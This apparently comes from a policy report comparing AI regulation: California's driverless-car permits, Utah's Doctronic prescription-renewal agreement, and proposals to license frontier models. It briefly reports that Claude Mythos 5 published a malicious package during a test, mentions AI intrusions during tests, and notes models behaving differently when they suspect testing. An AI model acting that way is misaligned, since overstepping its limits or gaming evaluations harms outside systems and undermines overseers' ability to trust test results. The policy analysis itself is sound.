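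This is strong evidence that Waymo's ordinary city driving is safer than people's. It is much weaker evidence about freeways, which were open to Waymo's public passengers for only about six months of the period. An injury rate also excludes near misses. If three cars enter a construction closure and injure no one because the workers happened to be further along the road, the rate does not change. The freeway ban may make travel more dangerous overall by sending passengers back to human drivers, but the published average is not enough to determine whether it does.

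Deaths are far rarer than injuries, so they take longer to measure. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet needs the following distance without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no worse:

$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275\ \text{million miles}$$

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published this calculation in 2016. They estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover the distance. Waymo has now covered almost all of it, but not without a death. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. Waymo was not to blame, but the crash belongs in any count of deaths in crashes involving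 its cars, and each death raises the distance required.

| Deaths observed | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

A regulator could count only deaths that the driverless car caused, but would then need a human rate calculated in the same way. The British standard is more demanding still, because the American average includes drunk drivers, who are involved in roughly 30 per cent of US road deaths. Leaving those deaths out lowers the rate to about 0.76 and raises the distance without a death to 393 million miles. This adjustment is rough because it does not remove the miles that drunk drivers cover.

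California's 50,000 test miles are 5,500 times too few to show anything useful about deaths. An average human driver would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of a fatal crash over that distance. Test miles can expose common faults but may well miss rarer ones. If a freeway closure appears once every 10,000 miles, for example, the 25,000 miles required for a new road type would include only two or three closures. Most evidence about rare dangers has to come from cars already in service, so the power to restrict a permit later probably matters more than the test for getting one.

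### What a traffic code could have caught

California's traffic code already required drivers to obey signs at road works and instructions from the police. The rules that Waymo's cars apparently broke were therefore clear, and the company had to certify that its cars were designed to follow them. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car commit a violation can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must send to the DMV within 72 hours. The notice creates a record of the violation even though there is no driver to ticket, but the DMV's section on notices sets no fine.

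More rules would not have helped the construction workers much. A ban on entering closures sets a goal for engineers, but the software still has to recognise a closure from whatever cones, lorries and flashing lights a road crew has put out that night. The state could also require a test on a track with closures. That would catch crude failures, but engineers could train the software on the track's layout without making it much better at recognising closures elsewhere.

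The Cruise crash is a harder case for rule-writers. Traffic law requires a driver to stop after injuring someone, and the car did stop. Legislators had never needed to add that a driver must not then move off with the injured person under the car. A rule for driverless cars written before October 2023 might well have required them to leave the traffic lane after a collision, because stalled robotaxis had been blocking streets and fire crews. Applied without exceptions, that rule would have required the manoeuvre that dragged the woman. The DMV's current rules still require companies to explain how a failing car will move away from traffic "to the extent practicable".

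It is now easy to write a better rule, requiring a car that has hit a person to stay still until a human has checked the scene. Even this rule needs exceptions for a fire or a car stopped on a railway crossing. A person in a remote control room could handle those cases, and California requires that emergency officials be able to reach remote staff within 30 seconds. A company must also direct its cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official message. These prescriptive rules apply to every company, and California wrote them after years of experience with individual permit holders. The FDA's special controls for LumineticsCore came about in much the same way.

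The permit rules made misrepresenting safety information grounds for immediate suspension, so they covered a video that stopped too early, which a traffic code does not.

### Delay, company data and divided authority

The haulage industry has the best complaint about delay. California kept driverless vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds off its roads until April 2026, a year after the company Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston. FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* attributes the trucks' absence partly to opposition from organised labour. The DMV then took a year and three rounds of public comment to change its rules. If driverless trucks turn out to be safer than trucks driven by tired people, the delay will have led to deaths.

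However, most of this delay came from a flat prohibition, which is a prescriptive rule. Officials had no power to approve a driverless truck, no matter how good its safety case. Where permits were available, driverless cars did enter service. CBS News reported that by November 2025 Waymo was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County.

Dependence on company data is a more serious weakness. After comments from the industry, the DMV let companies describe how their evidence supports the safety case instead of submitting all of it, since the evidence can be "highly technical and voluminous". The department can consult outside experts and demand more information, and companies sign their reports under penalty of perjury. But the rules require data recorders to store only the 30 seconds before a collision, which would not include the period when the Cruise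 car dragged the pedestrian.

Officials learned about the dragging from another agency, and a passing driver's video made the Interstate 280 incident widely known. The DMV can now demand information from a company in response to credible reports from the public. A regulator without a permit system would depend on company data at least as much and would have less leverage over a dishonest company. Britain's criminal offence is a useful addition because a company about to leave the market has little to fear from losing its permit.

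San Francisco complained about divided authority over driverless cars. City Attorney David Chiu noted in *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) that the DMV and the CPUC have overlapping powers. The city, whose fire crews had to deal with stalled cars, had asked the CPUC to make companies meet safety requirements before expanding. The CPUC authorised the expansion anyway, and less than three months later the DMV took Cruise's cars off the road. The 2026 rules do not change the CPUC's separate requirements, according to Inside Global Tech. When the DMV enlarged Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, the company still needed the CPUC's approval to carry passengers in San Diego.

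Overlap between agencies has one clear advantage, because a company that wants to hide something has to mislead several of them at once. If the DMV had been the only agency investigating Cruise, it might have taken much longer to discover the missing footage. A single regulator would be quicker and easier to hold responsible, but it would need to know about software, taxi services and the streets of every city. Britain has not found a single authority with all that knowledge. Under the 2024 Act, a driverless service that resembles a taxi needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority as well as a national permit.

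## Utah: negotiated permission for a single AI service

Utah negotiates a separate contract, called a regulatory mitigation agreement, with each company whose AI product conflicts with a state rule, whereas California applies one set of permit requirements to every driverless-car company. The best-known agreement allows a chatbot called Doctronic to renew prescriptions, which makes the chatbot a real counterpart to the hypothetical pharmacy chain's assistant.

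### What Utah can waive

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. Under Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024, amended 2026), anyone who uses or wants to use AI in the state may apply for an agreement that can set aside a state law or rule, lower the fines for breaking it, or give the applicant time to correct a violation before any penalty. Federal law still applies. Applicants must show that they have the skill and money to run a test responsibly, that consumers could benefit substantially, and that the test is small enough for its risks. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the activity must also sign the agreement.

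In return, each agreement must specify limits on use, safeguards, disclosures to consumers and reports to the state, and the office must audit the company regularly. The first term lasts at most 12 months. The office could originally extend it once but can now extend it twice, for a maximum of three years. The office may end an agreement at any time for any reason.

Under the statute, participants hold neither a licence nor an endorsement, but in practice an agreement works as a temporary licence because the company may not offer the service without it and must follow its terms. The agreement is also about as specific as a permit can be, covering "one named company, one described product, and one defined set of tasks".

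### The terms for Doctronic

The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title, and the service opened in January 2026. The state suspends enforcement of its unlicensed-practice rules for this activity only.

Doctronic may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. The agreement lists 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, asthma, diabetes and depression, and excludes controlled substances.

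A patient first proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle. The software checks a prescription database for more recent prescriptions, then asks about her condition, side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent laboratory tests. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal. It must pass the case to a doctor if the information conflicts or suggests a complication. The patient can ask for a human at any point, and a pharmacist can refer any renewal to one of Doctronic's doctors.

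The agreement reduces human checking in three phases. Doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy receives them, the next 1,000 afterwards, and then a monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent. The office later changed the first phase so that each group of drugs needs its own 250 renewals. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, so if these are the groups, doctors must check 2,250 renewals before the last group can enter the second phase. This is an improvement, since a good record with heartburn tablets is little evidence about blood thinners. But even after 250 renewals without a dangerous error, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, by the rule of three.

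Each month Doctronic must report how many renewals the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints or harm it knows of. If the company breaches its obligations and has no adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement lapses and the state can enforce its ordinary rules again. The agreement has no insurance clause, but according to Medical Economics (2026), Doctronic bought a malpractice policy that covers the AI. The office now requires every participant to carry such insurance or insure itself.

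### What the accuracy figures measure

Before the launch, Doctronic gave the state a study, co-written by its founders, that compared its AI with doctors in 500 remote urgent-care consultations. The AI's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81 per cent of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 per cent. Utah officials said the study helped inform their decision. It was weak evidence for prescription renewals, because urgent-care patients have new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on whether anything has changed in someone who already takes the drug. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, an analysis published in JAMA Health Forum in March 2026, found meaningful guardrails but limited evidence from before the launch, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

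Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed 91 per cent of the time. If that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved in 97 per cent of cases. When the AI declined to renew, doctors considered it too cautious 31 per cent of the time.

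The method behind the 97 per cent figure favoured the AI. Second opinions could only raise the figure, because nobody sought one on renewals that the first doctor had approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never learned that a patient's kidneys were failing, the doctor might approve the renewal too, and the case would count as agreement. The American College of Physicians (2026) also objected that agreement rates alone do not show that a system is safe to use independently. It wants independent evidence on whether the AI misses clinically significant problems.

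The state has begun an independent evaluation. The first update to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months after the launch, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had used a published risk scale to analyse the cases in which its AI and the doctors disagreed, and none of the cases it reported was rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

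The AI also completes far too few renewals for the third phase's monthly sample to reveal a rare danger. From January to September 2026, Doctronic received 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, or fewer than 67 a month, according to company data published by the radio station KUER and summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). At this volume, the sample would contain about three to seven renewals.

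### Safeguards that depend on one another

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) best illustrates what case-by-case review can do. It considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's full health record. The prescription database shows which drugs a patient has collected. A full record could also show worsening kidney function, a recent pregnancy or a doctor's decision to stop the drug, any of which might make an unchanged dose dangerous.

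A strict requirement would exclude patients without an accessible record unless they accepted a free video appointment. By one estimate, 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and they may be the people who need the service most. The office also pointed out that many human prescribers work without full records. Utah pharmacists can already give a 30-day emergency refill from their own files, it added, though it conceded that a pharmacist at least meets the patient.

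The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book the appointment, and record their reasons if they refuse both. It thought a strict requirement would add little safety because the drug list already left out the riskiest drugs and a doctor was checking every renewal in advance. Doctors no longer check every renewal in advance once a drug group enters the next phase, so the recommendation should probably become stricter then, but it doesn't. This condition would be hard to write into a statute for all renewal services, because how strict it should be depends on which drugs are on the list and who is checking the renewals.

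The first reason is also weaker than the office suggested. The office described the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the same memo proposed laboratory tests for several drugs on it. Patients taking the blood thinner apixaban, for example, would need current laboratory results on file. They would get only 30 days' supply at first and see a doctor at about day 90. Before each renewal, Doctronic would have to ask about bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned surgery, and refer the case to a doctor if the patient answered yes to any of these. The office proposed removing the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list, which has since happened.

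### From agreements to general rules

Some of Doctronic's terms have little to do with its software, so legislators could apply them to every company now.

| Condition | What it depends on | Ready to become a general rule? |
|---|---|---|
| No controlled substances | The drug's potential for abuse | Yes; every prescribing pilot so far has it |
| A human on request and a direct line for pharmacists | Very little that differs between services | Yes |
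| Bleeding questions before renewing a blood thinner | The drug | Yes, if experts keep the questions up to date |
| Health records encouraged but not required | The drug list and the amount of human checking | Not yet |
| When doctors may stop checking in advance | This system's record with these drugs | No |

Liability is another candidate. The office found that Doctronic had declared in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and had capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and it now forbids participants from broadly disclaiming liability.

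Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft statute that the office posted on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 legislature. Under the draft, no agreement could waive malpractice liability, and patients could sue whoever controls an autonomous clinical system as if that party were a health care provider. The draft defines "meaningful review" as evaluation of each output, before it reaches the patient, by a licensed clinician with the authority to reject it. Checking a sample would not count, and neither would review by a clinician with too many cases or too little time. The workload exclusion addresses the pharmacist who approves sixty renewals an hour, though the draft sets no maximum.

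A system that acts without meaningful review could operate only under an individual agreement, so Doctronic's second and third phases would still need one. It seems sensible to set general rules for liability and human review, and to permit autonomy case by case. The pilot clearly exposed the malpractice problem. It contributed less to the definition of review, much of which officials could have written without testing anything.

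Utah's first agreement, with the mental-health company ElizaChat in 2024, is a weaker example of learning from a pilot. It covered an app that schools can offer to teenagers, according to The Enterprise. In 2025 the state passed H.B. 452, which limits what mental-health chatbots may do with personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI. The idea for the law did not come from ElizaChat's results, because Fierce Healthcare's *Utah's new AI Office zeroes in on generative AI in mental healthcare* reported plans for a bill in the month the office opened. The stakes also differ, because ElizaChat supports students' well-being while Doctronic issues orders that pharmacists fill. Still, both companies could take their evidence to a state office, an option Illinois does not offer a company that wants to provide AI therapy.

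### Objections and the state's replies

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It argued that every refill requires clinical judgement, and that without reassessment patients may stay on outdated treatment for years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan and that doctors were still approving every renewal. This answered the immediate safety worry but not the objection to later phases. The board has since formed a working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals. Pharmacists have a more practical objection. One told Drug Topics (2026) that Doctronic, unlike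 a pharmacist, cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug.

Security researchers found weaknesses soon after the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. The state acknowledged potential vulnerabilities to deliberate manipulation, but judged that the safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users and that hard stops block controlled substances. This excludes the drugs patients have most reason to lie for, but a patient needs no technical skill to hide a side effect, and may do so to avoid a doctor's appointment.

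The legal objection is harder to answer. State and federal laws restrict prescribing to licensed professionals (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*), and Utah can waive only its own laws. Public Citizen (2026) backed suspending the programme pending a review of its legality. The office replies that its agreements leave the FDA's powers intact. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene (Associated Press, 2026, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*), but that does not settle what federal law permits.

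The office also stresses that a licensed doctor's name is on every prescription and that the licensing standards for doctors have not changed. That description does not fit Doctronic's agreement well, because the state promises not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. The doctor's name therefore adds less accountability than it appears to, although an injured patient can still sue.

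### Rivals and a growing queue

Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal and $39 for a video visit with a doctor. A rival without an agreement must have a clinician authorise every renewal, so it will struggle to match Doctronic's price once Doctronic's doctors stop checking renewals in advance. Doctronic also gains months of data it can use to argue for an extension. The state reduces this unfairness by publishing the agreements, letting any company apply, and barring participants from advertising their status without approval.

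Companies with agreements do not get equal terms either. Legion Health, which renews only psychiatric drugs, must reach more than 98 per cent agreement with doctors over its first 250 requests (at most four disagreements) and more than 99 per cent over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's original agreement set no pass mark, and its early results would miss Legion's first threshold at either 91 or 97 per cent. Officials had good reason to tighten the terms as they learned, but they should then apply the same test to Doctronic. The agreement allows this, since the office's director can amend the safety plan in writing.

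Supervision may become the main constraint. In July, Perrone reported that five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the refill programme. In October the state approved three more health pilots that could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, the State of Utah asked for help with about 40 further proposals. If the office approved them all, it would receive 540 monthly reports a year from these and its five current refill and treatment pilots, or about two every working day, in addition to its audits.

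Outside clinicians already review proposals, and the office will now also send new ones to approved third-party evaluators. That should help with the workload, provided the office keeps enough expertise to challenge the evaluators' findings. General rules would help more, because if a statute already covered controlled substances, liability and access to a human, officials could spend their time on the drug list, the evidence and the decision to let a system act alone.

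## Proposals to license frontier models, and the objections

Utah licenses one service at a time, whichever language model it runs on. In 2023 politicians, academics and some AI companies began to call for licences for the models themselves. That May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a US Senate committee for an agency that would license the most capable systems and could revoke their licences.

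### The proposals of 2023 to 2025

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out what such a licence might require. Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which would probably have needed licences themselves. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in a frontier model, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that a model can spread quickly once somebody leaks, steals or publishes it.

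One option is a licence to release a frontier model widely. The developer would have to show that it had tested for dangerous abilities, brought in outside experts and chosen safeguards to match the risk, and it would have to keep monitoring the model after release. A second licence could cover development, because a model could be stolen before it is released. To get this licence, a developer might have to protect its models against theft and assess the risks before each new training run. The US government already controls some research in this way. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

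Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing might be too burdensome for the models of 2023, which did not yet seem able to cause severe harm to public safety. Since the real intrusions of 2026, it has been much harder to say that models lack this ability.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for AI legislation. As Guha, Lawrence and colleagues summarise it in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, an independent body would license companies that offer sophisticated general-purpose models or AI for high-risk situations. The companies would have to register their models, accept audits, and run programmes for risk management, data governance, testing before release and incident reporting. These conditions cover how a company operates and don't set a level of safety that its model must reach. In September 2025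 the same senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying them.

In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) propose making every high-risk AI system unlawful until its provider shows that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. They favour acting early partly because a late ban can also hurt people. When Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, they write, many users who had come to depend on it were distressed.

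The proposals would also license the same technology for some uses and refuse it for others. Researchers found that people who searched for Parkinson's disease on Bing tended to have distinctive tremors in their mouse movements, which only software could detect. A hospital could get a licence to use this software for early diagnosis, but an insurer could not get one to turn away people with the tremors.

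The most detailed scheme is *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the procedure by which the US aviation regulator approves new types of aircraft.

| Stage | What the developer supplies | What the regulator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The amount of computation it will use for training | Whether this exceeds 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk |
| Before training | The design, forecasts of the model's abilities, and safety and security measures | Whether training may start |
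| During training | Tests of intermediate versions, and a plan for the final tests | What this model must satisfy, and whether to pause training |
| Before release | Test results and an argument for each requirement | Whether to approve the model, and for what conditions of use |
| After release | Repeated tests and monitoring | Whether the conditions still suffice |

The regulator can use the forecasts to decide whether to stop training. If a half-trained model is already much better than its developer predicted, the developer evidently does not understand what it is building. The requirements would combine a general code with special conditions for unusual designs, as in aviation, where the Airbus A380 needed 32 special conditions.

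### Licensing a model and licensing a deployment

A model licence would let a developer train or release a model, usually for many purposes and to customers it does not know. A deployment licence covers one operator's stated use, as Doctronic's agreement with Utah does. Anderljung and colleagues write about licensing "deployment", but they mean the wide release of a model. Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal is much closer to deployment licensing, and the senators' framework combines elements of both.

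*Certified Safe* falls in between. It proposes regulating the model and expressly excludes the products that other companies build on it, but the model would be approved only for a stated setting, such as a public website or internal use by trusted staff. These settings can still be broad, since people may use a public website for help with both algebra homework and chest pain. A developer whose model fails a requirement could either change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask for approval in a narrower setting.

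### How a safety case works

Without detailed rules, a licensing office needs some other way to judge applications. Several older dangerous industries use safety cases, in which the regulator normally sets an objective, such as a maximum risk, and the applicant argues that its system meets it. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the method to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough.

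A safety case consists of a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The case's conclusion holds only for the system and conditions described in the scope. In an illustration for a general model, Buhl and colleagues set the objective that the model have less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The argument is that the model lacks the necessary abilities, and the evidence comes from capability tests and from outsiders' attempts to make it misbehave.

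Doctronic's service makes an easier example. Suppose that the company wants to renew blood-pressure drugs under the third phase of its agreement, in which doctors check only a monthly sample. It claims that at most 1 renewal in 1,000 will be dangerous. (The claim and the argument are invented, but the terms and the volume of business are real.)

| Argument | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The software can only repeat an existing prescription | The agreement's ban on new drugs and changed doses, and tests of the software's limits | The old dose can be dangerous if the patient's kidneys have weakened |
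| It notices when something has changed | Its questions, the prescription database, and doctors' reviews of 1,250 earlier renewals | The doctors saw only what the AI had gathered |
| People catch the remaining errors | Pharmacists can refer any renewal, and doctors check 5 to 10 per cent | The patient may already be taking the drug when a doctor looks |

Suppose also that the doctors found no dangerous error in the 250 renewals of the first phase or the 1,000 of the second. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be 2.4 in 1,000, so the evidence does not support the claim. To support it, Doctronic would need 3,000 renewals without a dangerous error. That would take almost four years at its 2026 volume of fewer than 67 a month, and a Utah agreement can last only three years.

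If a doctor continues to check every renewal beforehand and catches nine in ten dangerous errors, at most 0.24 dangerous renewals per 1,000 would reach patients. That catch rate would need evidence. An official could reasonably approve the service only if the doctor's checks continue, and legislators would not have to decide how much checking every prescription service needs.

A safety case for a frontier model is much harder to write. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues expected the first ones to argue that a model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and warned that this argument would stop working as models improved. Developers would then have to argue that their safeguards can contain the model, or that it will reliably behave well, and no well-established methods existed in 2024 for showing either. The first argument no longer works for hacking, because no developer could now claim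 that its best model is unable to break into a company's computers. Good behaviour in tests is also weaker evidence when the model suspects that it is being tested.

### Safety cases compared with specific rules

Buhl and colleagues find that the main attraction of safety cases is their flexibility. A rule that requires a particular test can keep that test in use after better ones exist, and it gives developers no reason to do more. With a safety case, the developer, who knows the system best, does the work of choosing a method and defending that choice.

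Rules are more transparent than case-by-case licensing, because a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the regulator was strict or lazy. Regulators can reduce the problem by publishing their reasons.

A regulator has to weigh the cost of writing rules against the cost of judging cases, a trade-off Kaplow described. Complying with a rule usually costs developers less than case-by-case review, unless the rule requires something pointless. Reviewing each system separately is easiest to afford when a few rich companies make all the systems. This was roughly true of frontier models in 2024, but Buhl and colleagues were unsure whether it would last.

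They reach no firm view on gaming or capture. Companies look for loopholes in rules, but a weak safety case may get past a reviewer who has to rely on judgement. Lobbyists may find it easier to influence the writing of a rule than the review of a safety case. However, officials who review cases in private can more easily do favours, and they may come to depend on the industry's expertise if they never have to write rules. The people who write a safety case also know from the start what it has to conclude, so reviewers need to look for missing evidence. Critics have long complained that safety cases give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

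They conclude that safety cases suit frontier AI better than rules do, because the technology changes fast and developers know far more than regulators. Like Schuett and colleagues, they would add rules as knowledge improves. That seems right, and a second country could then copy the rules that the first drew from its cases.

### What would the regulator be approving?

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, doubts that drug-style approval fits frontier models. Carpenter (2024) first argues that the product is hard to define. A pill is the same in every pharmacy, but people may use a model as a filtered chatbot or as an agent that another firm has retrained and connected to its customers' files. Several companies share the work, so no single applicant controls the result. A bad drug injures the people who take it, but harm from a model can also spread from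 one place to others. During a test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed.

Carpenter's other main worry is risks with no known probability, which *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses further. When regulators suspect that a drug damages the liver, they know what liver damage looks like and only have to find out how often it happens. With frontier AI, analysts may be unable even to list the possible disasters, and they can't estimate the probability of a disaster that nobody has described.

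As a partial answer, they propose that one team write detailed scenarios of catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how likely and how costly each would be. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A federal programme has asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb on a particular street corner in Atlanta. In the simplest version of the mathematics, the total loss over *t* years is

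$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

where *N(t)* is the number of catastrophes in that time and *Z* is the cost of each. If the underwriters give a scenario a yearly chance of 1 in 200 and an average cost of 4 billion dollars, its expected cost is 20 million dollars a year. An analyst who relied on past events alone would have entered zero.

The figure is still a guess, because the underwriters have no claims to learn from, and it omits catastrophes that nobody has imagined. A licensing office may find the scenarios more useful than the numbers, because it could require each applicant to explain why its model would not cause them.

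Carpenter's objections are much weaker against a deployment licence. Doctronic's agreement defines the product as one company's service for one set of tasks. Doctors have known for decades what can go wrong with blood-pressure drugs, and a bad prescription renewal harms one patient.

Guha and colleagues see the same problem with testing as Wang and Barocas, because a general model is "taskless". Safety officials can design crash tests to resemble real crashes, but no test can resemble every use of such a model. The best reply is that some abilities are dangerous whoever the user is. A regulator can test whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon without knowing which companies will build products on it. But such testing works only for a short list of catastrophic abilities. It would not show whether the model gives good advice about apixaban, because that depends on the patients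 and on who checks the answers.

Updates complicate both kinds of licence. Guha and colleagues ask when a change is large enough to require a new application, and note that the FDA's median review of a standard drug application took about ten months in 2018. *Certified Safe* assumed a new generation of models every one or two years. In the second half of 2026 alone, testers published results for Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. An operator whose service runs on someone else's model faces the same changes, but needs to retest only one use and can sometimes keep the old version in the meantime.

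Only a model licence needs a threshold to decide which models it covers, and thresholds based on computing power become outdated. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that Mistral-7B, a model from late 2023, outperformed the best model of 2021, which was 40 times larger. A regulator can lower the threshold as methods improve, but would then have many more applicants.

### Licences and incumbents

Tom Wheeler oversaw more than three million licences to use the airwaves as chair of the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he recalls that the government meant broadcasting licences to serve the public, partly by promoting competition and a diversity of voices. Over time the industry got many of those obligations weakened or removed. The licences then mainly protected their holders, whose economic power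 became political power. Wheeler suspects that large AI companies asking for licences would welcome the same protection.

The comparison is imperfect. A broadcast licence excludes other applicants because two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place, but any number of companies could hold an AI licence. The FDA, for example, cleared a rival to the eye-screening software LumineticsCore two years after authorising the original.

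The cost of a licence can exclude smaller developers. If an application costs 20 million dollars, a company with revenue of 20 billion spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of 50 million spends 40%. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers. Another 2023 proposal, from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, would have required licences only from companies that were already dominant. Guha and colleagues point out that such a rule can miss an important developer, since OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT.

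This objection also applies to licensing deployments, as Doctronic's price advantage shows. However, a small company can more easily afford a review of one prescription service than of a frontier model.

Wheeler would replace licences with standards for the effects of all AI products, enforced by a new federal agency. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet limits on radio interference regardless of its design. This approach makes sense for interference, which engineers can easily measure. It would help less with "reasonably safe" medical advice, because someone would still have to decide what to measure.

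### Free speech and open weights

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download and modify. Requiring a licence to release a model would therefore sometimes mean requiring a licence to publish. Americans have good reason to be suspicious of such requirements, and in 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is less clear whether that protection extends to weights, which people cannot read as an argument or explanation.

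Malgieri and Pasquale answer the free-speech objection by comparing AI licences to parade permits, which cities may require to keep streets safe, provided they do so without favouring one opinion over another. They also cite a 2021 case in which an Illinois court applied a moderately strict test, rather than the strictest one, to a law restricting the facial recognition company Clearview AI.

Their comparison supports licences for uses such as face recognition better than licences for publication. It also creates a problem for licensing publication case by case. In a 1969 case about a parade in Birmingham, Alabama, the Supreme Court required permit laws to contain "narrow, objective, and definite standards" for officials to apply. If courts treated model weights as speech, an American regulator could not license their publication by open-ended judgement and would have to write the rules that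 licensing was supposed to make unnecessary.

The practical objection is that licensing would be hard to enforce. Wheeler remembers shutting down a pirate radio station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and predicts "pirate AI" built on models that anyone can download. Guha and colleagues add that open models let independent researchers find flaws, and that developers abroad may ignore an American licence. On the other hand, nobody can recall published weights, so copies will remain in use even if a regulator later discovers a danger and withdraws the licence. A safety case for publishing weights would also have to hold after strangers had removed the safeguards, which would be very hard to show for any model with dangerous abilities.

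A deployment licence avoids most of this dispute. A pharmacy chain could build its assistant on an open model and apply for permission to renew prescriptions, while the developer would remain free to publish the weights. Giving medical orders is also much easier to regulate as conduct than publishing a file.

### Why not regulate only the use?

Many critics of model licences would go further and not regulate the model at all. Wheeler notes that fraud and discrimination are illegal whether or not the offender used AI, and the people who deploy a system usually know most about the harm it could do. Guha and colleagues argue that a model can supply information about biological weapons, but making them still requires materials and a laboratory, and governments may do more good by controlling those. They add that people feared in 2010 that amateur biologists would soon make dangerous viruses at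 home, and this had not happened. But their evidence on what language models add to published knowledge dates from 2023, and the models have improved greatly since then.

This argument seems persuasive for ordinary harms. It also supports deployment licences, which regulate use. But a deployment licence restrains only people who apply for one, and a criminal who wants a model to write ransomware will not apply. Such a licence also would not have prevented the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, which happened during tests, with no customer involved. Anderljung and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that developers use models internally and try them on a small scale before any wide release.

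There is therefore a reasonable case for a narrow model licence that covers protection against theft, isolation during tests and a few abilities that could cause a catastrophe. It would leave medical advice, hiring and companionship to regulators who can see each service. Even this licence would require the government to decide how much evidence is enough to grant one. In 2026 the US government began clearing named models before Congress had settled that question.

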